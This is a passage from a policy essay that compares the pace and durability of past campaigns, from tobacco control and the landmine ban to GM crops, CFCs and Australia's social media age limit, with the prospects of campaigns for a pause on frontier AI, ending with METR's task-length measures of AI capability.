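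Tobacco control's victories have also lasted better than climate advocacy's. Congress could cut the climate tax credits with a simple majority. The tobacco settlement is a contract, and *The Master Settlement Agreement*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), notes that its terms are in some ways broader than the FDA's authority and that companies cannot challenge them as unconstitutional. Public attitudes have probably protected tobacco control too. The Trump administration eliminated the federal office on smoking, yet the smoking rate reached a new low in the same year. One year is too short to show what the cuts will do, but people who find smoking unpleasant will not start to like it because the office closed. The persistence of such attitudes is the best argument in either history for trying to change norms, though the change took decades.

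### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Nobody can work out how many years each obstacle added. The CDC acknowledges that it is difficult to measure even how much particular policies reduced smoking. But the obstacles are well known, and some matter much less for AI than others.

Smoking and climate change both do their worst harm slowly. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so companies had sold cigarettes to a whole generation before doctors saw the results. Some harms from AI appear much faster. A company may find out the same day that an AI agent has broken into its computers. But nobody can study the risk of extinction the way Doll and Hill studied smoking, by comparing people who had lung cancer with people who didn't. Campaigners may therefore get evidence on hacking or fraud within months, but none on extinction until it is too late to use.

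People also resent risks that others impose on them. For years Americans saw smoking as the smoker's own business, until concern about second-hand smoke changed that. In 1970, well before the evidence was firm, 72 percent of women who had never smoked wanted smoking restricted to fewer public places. AI campaigners do not need to wait for a similar discovery, because an AI catastrophe would harm non-users as much as users. They therefore avoid an obstacle that tobacco campaigners took about twenty years to overcome.

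AI has no close equivalent to nicotine addiction. Addiction made smokers want to believe that cigarettes were safe, and made it hard to quit when they knew otherwise. Hospitals and ministries that depend on AI would resist losing the systems they use, but a pause on new models would not take those systems away.

A coal power station can run for forty years or more, and its owners lose money if a government closes it early. Data centres are expensive too, but their chips go out of date within several years, and they could keep running existing models throughout a pause in AI development. Their owners would still object, since many borrowed money expecting to sell better models.

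Industry-funded doubt delayed both tobacco control and climate advocacy, sometimes through the same people. The physicist Frederick Seitz advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on research before he became a leading sceptic of climate science. As late as 1994, seven tobacco executives told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. By contrast, several AI executives have warned in public that their products could be catastrophic, and Amodei has called for the industry to slow down. AI campaigners therefore have less need to prove that the danger deserves attention. But a company can admit that a risk exists and still fight the rules that would reduce it. The industry's political action committees spend money on candidates, which does not require disputing any science.

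Tobacco companies also delayed action by means other than spreading doubt. CDC describes how magazines that depended on cigarette advertising published less about the dangers of smoking. The American Medical Association took more than twenty years to adopt a clear position, partly because it wanted tobacco-state congressmen to help it fight government health insurance. Doctors, who understood the evidence best, changed their own behaviour long before the association did, and the share who smoked fell from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent in 1964. AI researchers who worry about their work while their companies continue it are in a somewhat similar position.

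The lost lawsuits are a mixed precedent. Courts award damages for harm that has already happened, so lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a first catastrophe. In the tobacco case, they were most useful for forcing the companies to open their files, but that happened about forty years after the meeting at which executives planned their response. Outsiders are learning faster what people inside AI companies think, because employees such as Jacob Coxon have shared their views publicly.

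AI differs most from climate change in the number of people who have to agree. Almost every country burns fossil fuels, and each gains from letting the others make the cuts. Only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government that wanted to limit the training of new models would have far fewer places to monitor than one that wanted to limit carbon dioxide emissions.

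The American tobacco industry was concentrated, and it resisted regulation for decades. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A few large companies each have a lot to lose from a new rule, so each has good reason to pay for opposing it, and they can easily see whether the others are paying their share. Millions of people who would each gain a little have much more trouble organising. A few men could plan the tobacco industry's response in one meeting. Concentration helped the states only at the end, when four companies with most of the market signed a settlement, which more than 40 smaller companies later joined. An industry with few companies is easier to regulate once a government has decided to act, but persuading the government to act isn't necessarily easier.

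Restricting AI also raises a concern about foreign competition that restricting tobacco did not. The United States could restrict smoking regardless of what other countries did, because smoking gave those countries no advantage over it. With AI, American politicians worry that if their companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, much as senators in 1997 worried about emissions limits that would apply to American factories but not Chinese ones. An agreement on AI would need far fewer governments than a climate agreement, but it would have to include the United States and China, which are each other's main rivals.

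Because of these differences, the full length of either history is a poor forecast for AI. AI campaigners would not have to wait for a disease to develop or for power stations to wear out, but they would still have to overcome a rich industry and win over at least two governments. Those tasks alone took decades in the older cases.

### Ten American victories

Tobacco and climate may be unusually slow. Bridgespan, a group that advises donors and nonprofits, made a broader comparison in *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024). It covers ten major changes in American federal policy over the past century, some progressive and some conservative. The average victory took about 25 years and followed at least 40 smaller ones. The years are counted from the founding of an "intermediary", the study's term for an organisation devoted to winning one particular goal through a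 national strategy.

| Change | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing reform | 2007 | First Step Act, 2018 | 11 |
| Marriage equality | 2003 | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 2015 | 12 |
| Disability rights | 1974 | Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | 16 |
| Legal abortion | 1955 | *Roe v. Wade*, 1973 | 18 |
| Social security | 1930 | Social Security Act amendments, 1950 | 20 |
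| Environmental protection | 1951 | Clean Water Act, 1972 | 21 |
| Women's suffrage | 1890 | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 30 |
| Gun rights | 1977 | *District of Columbia v. Heller*, 2008 | 31 |
| Abortion restriction | 1974 | *Dobbs v. Jackson*, 2022 | 48 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1970 | Presidential support, 2022 | 52 |

Two very long campaigns raise the average, and half of the ten took twenty years or less. The longest ends in 2022 with President Biden's support for decriminalising marijuana, which is not strictly a victory because Congress had passed no law to do it. Without that campaign, the average is 23 years.

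Other dates are just as open to argument. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, but Foster and colleagues end their count at the 1950 amendments. American women held their first convention on their rights at Seneca Falls in 1848, and counting from then would make the campaign for the vote 72 years long instead of 30. The National Rifle Association was founded in 1871 but became a political force only about a century later. Even the shortest case, sentencing reform, could have taken about 20 years instead of 11, because Foster and colleagues themselves write that a movement began to emerge in the late 1990s.

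The average time to victory among successful movements cannot show how long a new movement should expect to wait, because it leaves out the movements that never won. The sociologist William Gamson avoided this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by sampling 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, whether or not they succeeded. According to *Social Movements and Public Policy* (Meyer 2003), Gamson considered what each group had won up to 15 years after its challenge peaked. About half had gained at least some of what they wanted, and the other half had gained nothing.

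### Marriage equality

How long the campaign for same-sex marriage took depends heavily on the starting date. Freedom to Marry, the organisation that led the final campaign, began work in 2003, 12 years before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Foster and colleagues also give a figure of 22 years, counting from a 1993 ruling in Hawaii that allowed a lawsuit by same-sex couples to go ahead. The count could start even earlier, in 1970, when two men in Minnesota applied for a marriage licence. The Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1972.

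Foster and colleagues count 88 smaller victories and at least 23 major setbacks in the campaign for same-sex marriage. Hawaii's voters changed their constitution to stop the state's court from legalizing it, and in 1996 Congress passed a law refusing federal recognition to same-sex marriages. Vermont created civil unions in 2000, and in 2003 a court made Massachusetts the first state to allow same-sex marriage. In 2008, Californians voted to take away the right to marry within months of a court granting it. Campaigners lost 30 ballot measures in a row before they won any.

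After the loss in California, campaigners shifted from talking about tax treatment and hospital visits to talking about love and commitment, because their research showed that most people thought of marriage in those terms. Nine states allowed same-sex marriage at the end of 2012, and 37 did by the time the Supreme Court ruled two and a half years later. Someone projecting from the pace of change in 2008 would have expected the campaign to take several more decades.

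That acceleration is encouraging for AI campaigners, but they would struggle to copy the method. Massachusetts could marry same-sex couples regardless of the law in Texas, and each wedding let people elsewhere see that no harm followed. One state can require AI companies to publish safety plans, and others can learn from the results. But a single state cannot pause frontier AI, because a company could train its models elsewhere. Same-sex marriage also did not cost any major industry money.

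The 12-year figure is also too optimistic for new organisations, because Freedom to Marry inherited ten years of lawsuits and a gay rights movement that was several decades old. PauseAI and ControlAI began with some expert research and almost no organised public support. Solomon, who co-wrote the study, was Freedom to Marry's national campaign director, and the study encourages donors to fund similar organisations. He therefore has a reason to emphasise what Freedom to Marry achieved, although the study gives both dates.

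### Campaigns against governments

Some mass movements win much sooner. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* summarises research by Ilker Kalin and colleagues. They examined 381 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2013, all with very large aims, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupying army or winning self-determination. Within a year of starting, 30 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 9 percent of the violent ones. Within three years, the figures were 51 percent and 13 percent.

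Campaigns won faster when many people took part from the beginning or kept taking part, and when a major foreign power supported them. Kalin suggests that activists may do better to take visible action only once they have broad support. The three-year figure leaves out time spent building that support, because it counts from the first protests. If a group spends ten years building support and then brings down a president in six months, only the six months are counted.

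These results are a poor guide to how long an AI campaign would take. Kalin and colleagues excluded protests on a single issue, and bringing down a government differs from regulating an industry. A ruler depends on soldiers and officials who obey orders, and can lose power in a day if enough of them stop. Regulation needs a government that works well enough to write technical standards and enforce them for years against companies with good lawyers. Protesters who want a pause in AI therefore need the state's help, whereas the campaigns in the study were trying to defeat a state or break away from one. They also need a second government to do the same, and that government may not tolerate protests.

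Mass protest may have become less effective since most of those campaigns. The Harvard Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have failed. Governments have had time to study what brought down their neighbours, and an industry that expects a campaign against it can likewise study past campaigns.

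## Campaigns that won within a few years

Some campaigns have won limits on a technology far sooner than tobacco control did. Biologists suspended certain genetic experiments in 1974 soon after a few colleagues asked them to, and in 2024 Australia's parliament voted to keep children off social media six months after a state premier took up the idea. People usually cite such cases because they were quick, so they show that fast wins happen but not how often. Some also built on work done before the dates usually given for their start.

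### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

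In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would add DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

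This was hardly a movement, since the people who asked for the pause were among the few who could do the experiments. One agency could withhold funding from anyone who ignored its rules, and no company yet sold a product made this way. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI developers for a similar voluntary pause, but its signatories did not run the leading laboratories, which were already competing for customers.

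Outsiders did win a temporary halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in July 1976. The halt lasted about seven months, until a committee of residents recommended letting the experiments go ahead under slightly stricter rules. Trazzi's demand that San Francisco enforce an AI pause within the city therefore has a precedent, although an AI company can move its training more easily than a university can move its laboratories.

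### A treaty without the strongest states

Six non-governmental organisations began a campaign to ban landmines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. A 1980 weapons convention already covered mines, but its members made decisions by consensus. A review conference in May 1996 tightened the rules but did not ban mines, although more than 40 countries wanted to.

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998) recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the governments attending, only about 50 of which had publicly supported a complete ban. Fourteen months after the conference, 121 governments signed the ban.

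Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech, borrowing from the failed talks and the convention on chemical weapons, so diplomats could argue over wording from the start. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, delegates could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote, and only governments that had already endorsed a ban could vote. Some governments wanted a detailed inspection system. The Red Cross, for which Maslen and Herby worked, advised them not to let that question delay the ban, and the treaty relies largely on governments' own reports.

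The United States asked for an exception to keep its mines in Korea and another for mines packed together with anti-tank weapons. The other delegations refused both, and the United States never joined. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2026) notes that China and Russia also stayed out.

Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened. Maslen and Herby list the resulting media attention among the reasons the conference succeeded. But 97 governments had endorsed the ban in June, and Austria was already on its third draft of the treaty, so her death can explain only the last step.

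### A halt made from national bans

The first shipments of genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe in 1996. That March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, and a year later Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Both events made people more suspicious of what scientists and officials told them about food and biology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM technology rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

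European law let a national government suspend a genetically modified (GM) crop that the European Union had approved, and in 1997 several governments did so. Campaigners also pressured supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments said they would block all new approvals, which was enough to halt approvals across the European Union.

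Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, is confident that protests were decisive in this case. He spent 70 to 80 hours on it and surveyed six historians, so he knows it much better than the others he has written about. The protests were small, and no march seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. Some activists occupied offices of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, and others destroyed test fields. Monsanto, then worth more than $25 billion, lost despite spending $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

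The dates alone understate how much help the campaigners had. Green parties and environmental groups had been questioning genetic engineering since the 1980s, and by the late 1990s Greens sat in the French and German governments. Harrison told a reader that existing movements could use the events of the late 1990s partly because they had started mobilising a decade earlier.

Most scientists now consider approved GM crops no riskier to eat than ordinary ones, so this win over a powerful industry was arguably a mistake. Geoffrey Miller, who supports an AI pause and commented on Harrison's review, thinks campaigners can still learn from the campaign's tactics. He is right, but the case also supports Leicht's worry that a movement can quickly lock in a bad rule.

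### A treaty that the strongest state wanted

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the theory, and by 1978 the United States had banned most CFC sprays. Manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps, so this first step cost little.

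The next steps took longer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which would roughly halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The discovery of the ozone hole probably mattered more for public attention than for the terms of the treaty. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later played down the hole's influence because, during the negotiations, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

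American interests explain much more. Harrison cites an estimate that, even if no other country had joined, the protocol would have cost the United States $21 billion and brought it benefits worth about $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The chemical company DuPont had also realised that worldwide limits would create a market for the substitutes it was developing. The Senate ratified the protocol with no votes against, and nine years later it opposed the kind of climate agreement reached at Kyoto.

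Activists had more effect at the beginning and afterwards. Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of CFC sprays in Britain, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation, which helped governments strengthen the Montreal Protocol in 1990. Harrison is unsure how much credit the boycott deserves, since companies' financial interests were changing anyway.

### A law that passed in six months

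Australia's social media law is the fastest case. It requires the big platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Kaye (2024) traces the law to May 2024, when the wife of Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, read *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's bestseller blaming smartphones and social media for teenagers' poor mental health. She told her husband to do something about it. He announced a plan for his own state in September, the prime minister promised a national version the next day, and parliament passed it on November 28. The law took effect in December 2025.

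The campaign had powerful backers. News Corp, the country's largest newspaper publisher, began campaigning for a ban that May, two months after Meta had said it would stop paying news outlets for their work. Capital Brief, an Australian news site, thought a radio host, Michael Wipfli, and an advertising executive, Rob Galluzzo, were even more influential. An election was due in early 2025, and support for the ban rose from 61 percent in August to 77 percent by the time the ban passed. Haidt's claims had serious academic critics, but *Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle*, a University of Sydney paper, finds that politicians responded to his language of addiction.

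Even here the subject was not new. In 2021 Frances Haugen had leaked documents showing what Meta knew about its platforms' effects on teenagers, and France and Florida had already passed laws on it. Malinauskas had asked Robert French, a former High Court judge, to work out how a ban could operate, and parliament adopted some of French's recommendations.

The law has changed children's behaviour much less than its supporters hoped. The proportion of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December 2025 to 42.1 percent in March 2026, and the proportion using social media at all fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 adolescents from before the ban until three months after it began, and found that more than 85 percent of those under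 16 kept using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or a relative's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Parliament could pass the law in six months because it left the difficult task of checking people's ages to companies that had little wish to do it.

An AI pause could follow the same pattern. A legislature could take only months to ban training above some limit, but someone would still have to find out who was breaking the ban. One secret training run might defeat the purpose of a pause, whereas a few children with fake accounts do not defeat the purpose of Australia's law.

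### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. PauseAI's demand has much the same form, since it also needs rival powers to stop together and check on each other.

The nuclear freeze campaign grew faster than any AI campaign has. On June 12, 1982, up to a million people marched in New York. Millions signed petitions, voters in nine states approved the freeze proposal, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution for it. But the resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected the freeze. President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union froze its arsenal.

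Harrison argues that the campaign changed policy anyway. Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told the protesters that he was with them. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control stayed in the news, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and in 1991 to cut their long-range ones. The historian Lawrence Wittner also gives the protesters much of the credit.

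There are good reasons to give the protesters less credit. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades. He proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the biggest American march, although huge crowds had already protested in Western Europe. The Soviet Union rejected the idea, and talks succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking. Reagan's supporters also argue that a freeze would have left Soviet missiles in place and given Moscow no reason to bargain over them.

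Both accounts may be partly right, because protest can make a president want an agreement without giving the other side a reason to sign one. Even a very successful American campaign on AI could likewise persuade a president but give other countries no reason to sign. The freeze movement also had plenty of earlier organising to draw on. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy was founded in 1957, and campaigners had helped win a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

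### How much the protests contributed

Harrison's review covers the freeze, CFCs and GM crops, along with geoengineering experiments, fossil fuels, nuclear power and the nuclear weapons programmes of Sweden and Kazakhstan. He wrote it to answer the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, who argued in *The Coming Wave* that societies almost never hold back a general-purpose technology such as electricity. Harrison replies that those technologies are the wrong comparison for AI because individual inventors developed many of them, whereas a few very rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between governments. He therefore looked for technologies with similar forces behind them and similar reasons for restraint.

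For each case he estimates how much the protests raised the chance of the outcome, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| European halt on GM crops | 30 to 50 points |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20 to 40 points |
| Later nuclear treaties | 5 to 15 points |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 points |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1 to 10 points |

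These are Harrison's own judgements, made after two to four hours of reading on most cases, and he says he may have missed important factors. He has taken part in AI protests and says he tried to limit how much that affected his work. He also picked cases in which protesters might have had some influence, so his review cannot give a success rate. Gamson's sample is better for estimating one because it included groups that failed.

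A reader, Jobst Heitzig, found a flaw in the original calculation. Harrison had subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100 percent, as if protest had made success certain. If an outcome had a 40 percent chance without protest and a 60 percent chance with it, the original method would give protest an effect of 60 percentage points instead of 20. Harrison corrected the definition, but the ranges remain rough.

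Even so, the pattern is plausible. His estimates are highest where protesters faced their own governments or a company that wanted them as customers, and much lower for agreements between countries, which is what a pause treaty would be.

### How quick the wins were

The table compares the usual dates with a plausible earlier start for each case.

| Case | Usual dates | Years | Earlier start | Years from then |
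|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 1974–1976 | 2 | Berg postpones his experiment, 1971 | 5 |
| Landmine ban | 1992–1997 | 5 | First treaty limits on mines, 1980 | 17 |
| European halt on GM crops | 1996–1999 | 3 | First campaigns, 1980s | About 15 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974–1987 | 13 | Ozone worries about supersonic aircraft, 1971 | 16 |
| Australian age limit | May–November 2024 | 0.5 | Haugen's leak, 2021 | 3 |
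| Nuclear freeze | 1980 onwards | Not won | Sane Nuclear Policy committee, 1957 | Not won |

Three of the five wins took roughly 15 years or more if earlier work is counted. That is still faster than the 25-year average in Foster and colleagues' study of American victories, but slower than the usual dates suggest. The other two were quick even by this count, but they are also the most unusual. Scientists restrained themselves in one, and in the other a government passed a popular law against foreign companies and left enforcement for later.

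Today's AI campaign groups date from 2023. If they took as long to succeed as the GM or landmine campaigns, measured from those campaigns' earlier starts, they would win around 2040. They could treat earlier expert warnings as groundwork, but the experts left them few local groups or allied parties.

### What made them quick

Several conditions might explain the speed of these cases.

| Case | Few people had to agree | Substitutes | Low cost to the strongest states | Legal text ready | Shock |
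|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Landmines | No | Partly | No, so they stayed out | Yes | Late |
| GM crops | Yes | Yes | Yes, within Europe | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Australian age limit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Having few decision-makers helps a campaign, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. More than a hundred governments agreed to ban landmines, while the only two governments needed for a nuclear freeze did not agree to one. A shock isn't necessary either, since biologists stopped their experiments though no accident had occurred. A shock can also help when it comes from outside the technology, as it did with GM crops.

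A prepared text saved time wherever one existed. Austria's draft is the clearest example, and European law already contained the clause that governments used against GM crops. French's report gave Australian ministers something to work from. Forsberg's proposal, by contrast, was a short call to action that left verification to future negotiators.

The size of the sacrifice required comes closest to distinguishing the wins from the failure. In four of the five wins, the strongest governments involved gave up little, and in the fifth the others went ahead without them. Substitutes matter largely because they reduce what people have to give up. European shoppers could eat ordinary maize, and biologists could use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. Six cases can't prove this, particularly since the freeze lacked several conditions at once, but the tobacco and climate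 histories fit it too.

Whether governments think limits are worth accepting also depends on what harm they believe the limits would prevent. The United States came to see CFC limits as in its own interest once officials accepted how many people would otherwise die of skin cancer. Harrison suggests that countries racing to build AI could in theory be in the same position, if they are in what he calls a "suicide race". A government that believed this would want to stop for its own sake.

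### Which conditions frontier AI meets

AI partly meets the first condition. Only a few companies and governments would have to agree to a pause, but they would have to include the United States and China, whereas the landmine campaigners went ahead without either country.

Users could keep today's models as a substitute. But as Harrison points out, developers have nothing to replace frontier models the way new refrigerants replaced CFCs, so none of them stands to gain from a phase-out as DuPont did. A developer that already leads might gain a little from a rule that stopped its rivals from catching up.

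AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like CFCs in how much there is to lose by restricting it. Mikhail Samin, another of Harrison's readers, objected that none of the industries in the review could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers didn't see any of those technologies as uniquely important for competing with other countries. Harrison replied that what companies spend matters more than what they could spend, that Reagan's security advisers had resisted arms control, and that some Swedish politicians thought their country needed the bomb. Samin is right about the incentives, because Sweden gave up a weapon that would have offered it little protection, whereas American and Chinese leaders expect AI to add a great deal to their power.

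Parts of Harrison's comparison are out of date. In 2023 he thought the AI industry was lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had, which spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million in 2025. On the other hand, he considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause, and campaigners have since gained some, including Senator Sanders and more than 70 British parliamentarians. Unlike the Greens who helped to stop GM crops, however, most of these allies are not in government.

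Part of the treaty text already exists in PauseAI's proposal and the American and British bills. Campaigners lack a government willing to do what Austria did for the landmine treaty, which was to show other governments a full draft and revise it after each meeting. They would also need a tested way to detect secret AI training. Governments could postpone inspection in the landmine treaty because civilians elsewhere still benefited if one country cheated.

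AI has produced alarming incidents, such as agents hacking real companies, but nothing that people agree on the way they came to agree on the ozone hole. Another of Harrison's readers, Michael Dello, observed that people had used nearly all of these technologies before restricting them, and that restricting very powerful AI only after using it might be too late. Recombinant DNA and geoengineering are the exceptions. In 2021 a Harvard team postponed a test flight in Sweden to prepare for research on reflecting sunlight, about a month after environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council wrote to oppose it. Both cases involved university scientists, who tend to care more about such objections than companies with billions invested do. Harrison concludes that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research.

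### Whether quick wins last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happens to American reforms after Congress passes them. He chose laws that helped the general public but hurt organised interests, which is also how pause campaigners describe what they want.

Some of these laws lasted and others did not. In 1978 Congress stopped the government from setting air fares, and it later closed the agency that had set them. New airlines entered the market, older ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, and the old system soon became hard to restore. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates. But the committees that had granted the breaks could still grant more, the lobbyists who wanted them stayed in Washington, and Congress restored many of them over the following years.

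Both laws passed within about four years of becoming serious proposals, so their speed can't explain the difference in how well they lasted. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and if people make investments that pay off only while the new policy continues.

Once chemical companies had built factories for CFC substitutes, they wanted governments to enforce the Montreal Protocol's limits against anyone still selling CFCs. Governments tightened the limits several times, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

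The formal halt on GM crops lasted only until 2004, and two years later the World Trade Organization ruled that the halt had broken trade rules. By then the halt had changed the market. European supermarkets had promised customers food without GM ingredients, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, leaving one fewer company to lobby for change. Europe imports GM crops but grows about 100,000 hectares of them a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

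The National Institutes of Health had a better reason for relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines step by step from 1978. Experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Many pause proposals are meant to work like this, with limits that ease as evidence of safety accumulates. But the biologists could test whether their bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and nobody has an equally simple test for whether people would keep control of a superintelligence.

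Australia's law has not yet been shown to work. In June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). In November the High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges, one from the forum Reddit and one from a rights group (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Britain, France and several other countries have moved towards similar laws. If those pass, platforms will have more reason to build age checks that work, and the Australian law will be harder to undo.

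No country left the landmine ban for a quarter of a century. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to leave in December 2025, with Finland and Poland about to follow. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not allow this. All five departing countries border Russia, and none joined before 2003.

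The treaty still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), although mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. The ban also seems to have influenced the United States for many years, even though it never signed. Abramson notes that the country produced no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint may be ending, since in December 2025 the defence secretary ordered a new policy allowing commanders to use mines anywhere.

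An AI pause won quickly would be fragile by Patashnik's standard. The companies would keep their chips, their researchers and their reasons to start again, and few businesses would depend on the pause continuing, apart from those that test models or monitor data centres. Enforcement would also become harder each year as training became cheaper. Campaigners could make a pause more durable by creating a permanent inspectorate or requiring chipmakers to build monitoring into their products.

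How long a pause has to last depends on its purpose. PauseAI wants time for governments to agree on safety standards, so a pause that collapsed after five years could still be enough if they had used the time to do so. ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence would have to last as long as anyone could build it, including the years when governments most feared falling behind a rival. Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

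## How fast AI and the means of governing it are changing

Landmines worked in much the same way in 1997, when governments agreed to ban them, as in 1992, when the campaign against them began. AI models can do far more after five years, or even one, and governments keep changing the laws and orders they use to control them. A new model can make the rule a campaign wants useless, and an election can end or revive its chances of passing.

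### Measuring capability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a programming task that would take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

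Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half for any value of b. If b is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the model should complete two thirds of four-hour tasks and 80 percent of two-hour tasks.

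Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of less than four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours and twenty minutes. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days when METR counted only models released since 2023, and 89 days when it counted only those released since 2024.

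Even specialists have underestimated the pace of progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of passing 40. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

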